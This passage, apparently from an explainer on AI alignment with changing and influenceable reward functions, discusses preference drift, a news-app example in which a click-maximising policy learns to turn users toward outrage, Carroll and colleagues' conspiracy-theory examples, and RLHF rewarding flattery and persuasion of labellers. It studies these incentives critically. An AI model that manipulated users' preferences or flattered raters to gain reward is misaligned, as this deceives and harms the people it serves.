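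PEARL's threshold is much lower than this, because it only requires an error to exceed the user's running average. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, 42% of them are larger than the average size even when nothing has changed. PEARL raised the uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so many of these increases were probably responses to noise. This may explain why raising it after every interaction worked almost as well.

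Waiting for several large errors helps rule out noise. Naghdi and Baheri add up evidence from squared errors until it passes a threshold, and in their simulations with abrupt changes, the typical delay was less than 15 rounds. But repeated errors can also come from a new kind of case. If a user who has only asked about cooking starts asking about tax law, the predictor may be wrong every time, even though the user still wants clear and accurate answers.

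Developers can distinguish these explanations by asking the user to re-rate an answer they have rated before. Suppose the user once gave a cooking answer 0.8. If they give it 0.8 again, the old labels are still valid, and the predictor needs more labels about tax law. If they repeatedly give it 0.2, the old label is out of date. Discarding old labels would be right only in the second case. This check would not show whether the system caused the change.

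### Systems that gain from changing their users

An online predictor that follows every change can reward a policy for causing changes that lead to higher ratings. Suppose a news app shows a user one article a day and earns a point for every click. The user clicks on 40% of varied articles. If the app shows only outrage, the user clicks on 20% of the articles for the first five days, then acquires a taste for them and clicks on 60%. Over 30 days, varied articles earn 12 points, while outrage earns 16 (1 in the first five days and 15 in the remaining 25). A policy trained to maximise clicks over a month will learn to change the user without being told to, even if its predictor is accurate every day.

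*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reviews a debate about how to remove this incentive. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems *myopic*, so that they optimize only for the immediate reward. A myopic news app would choose the varied articles because their immediate reward is higher (40% versus 20%). In the example, changing the user earns the app more reward only when it plans more than ten days ahead.

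Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simple model where a person can move irreversibly from one set of preferences to another. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the move, because any temporary loss of reward becomes negligible over a long enough period.

A short horizon is also risky. Clickbait attracts a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later, and a myopic system counts only the click. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Changing the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

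### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Whether influence is good or bad depends on which of the person's preferences should count. To make this choice explicit, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world.

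In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally values doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, who values them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his ordinary self.

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the system acts ten times. His initial preferences can judge all ten actions ($\theta_0$), his preferences at each moment can judge the action taken then ($\theta_t$), or his final preferences can judge everything in hindsight ($\theta_H$). The totals are:

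| Preferences that count | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 |
| Current, at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 |

If each conspiracy theory is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first loses 100 points and the next nine gain 900 in total, so influencing him is worthwhile if the system acts at least three times. If his final preferences are used instead, influencing him is worthwhile even if the system acts only once, because the converted Bob also approves of his own conversion.

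The middle row adds points from two different selves, which assumes that both use the same scale. If Bob compared options instead of giving points, his choices couldn't show whether they do. Subtracting 95 from both of the conspiracy theorist's values doesn't change his choice, but it lowers the system's total for showing him the theories from 800 to −55. A predictor trained on comparisons could therefore favour either policy, depending on an arbitrary constant.

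### The case for each standard

The best argument for following a person's initial preferences is that the system has not yet had a chance to change them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant cannot help her keep this resolution if it obeys whatever she wants at the moment, but if it obeys her initial wish forever, she can never legitimately change her mind. Similarly, if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that followed his initial preferences would have to keep him one.

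Following someone's initial preferences can even require a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original ambition.

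The advantage of current preferences is that they belong to the person living through each moment. A system that respects them responds to Derek's unhappiness and lets Alice revise a decision she has come to regret. But it gives Bob little protection against a later conversion, because after it happens, his earlier self can no longer object.

Final preferences may be the best informed. A student who hates algebra in September may judge the lessons better in June. People can also assess the whole course of events only after it has ended. But if the system can shape that final judgement, it gains from doing so, as the policy did in Williams and colleagues' advice conversations.

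The reward values alone don't determine which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same reward values as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once a nudge has got her moving, she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and disapprove of influencing Bob, but a rule based only on the rewards has to treat them alike. Treating the cognitive state as part of the world's state doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which self's values go into the single reward function.

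### What existing methods encourage

Most developers never explicitly choose one of these standards, but their training methods resemble one or another. Carroll and colleagues compare them as follows:

- Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period count current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Such systems gain from making users easier to please.
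- A reward model that developers train once and then use for a long time can amount to counting initial preferences. It can lock in what people wanted when they labelled the data.
- Standard RLHF for language models resembles final preferences, because labellers judge an answer after reading it. A policy can gain by persuading them through flattery, an authoritative tone or hidden information.

Sycophancy, as in the GPT-4o episode, fits the third description. These parallels rely on simplifications. In standard RLHF, for instance, the policy usually trains on one answer at a time, so training does not directly reward it for changing what a user will want next month. Training on long conversations or repeated use could create that incentive. Regular retraining would not necessarily remove it, because people whose preferences have already changed would supply the new labels.

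Carroll and colleagues conclude that existing methods can reward systems for influencing people in ways they may not want. Their evidence comes from small theoretical examples with invented rewards, in which the system knows exactly how its actions will change the person. These examples prove that each standard can fail, but they can't show how often deployed systems change their users' preferences. To measure that, researchers need to know how people's preferences would have developed without the system, which is hard to establish for a product that almost everyone uses.

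They also compare five other standards, and all eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious. One judges the system by the preferences people would have had without it. This protects Bob, who would have remained his ordinary self, but the assistant would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition. The most cautious standard accepts a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as having no system. It rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, because his ordinary self objects, but it also leaves Diana on the couch, because her tired self objects to every nudge.
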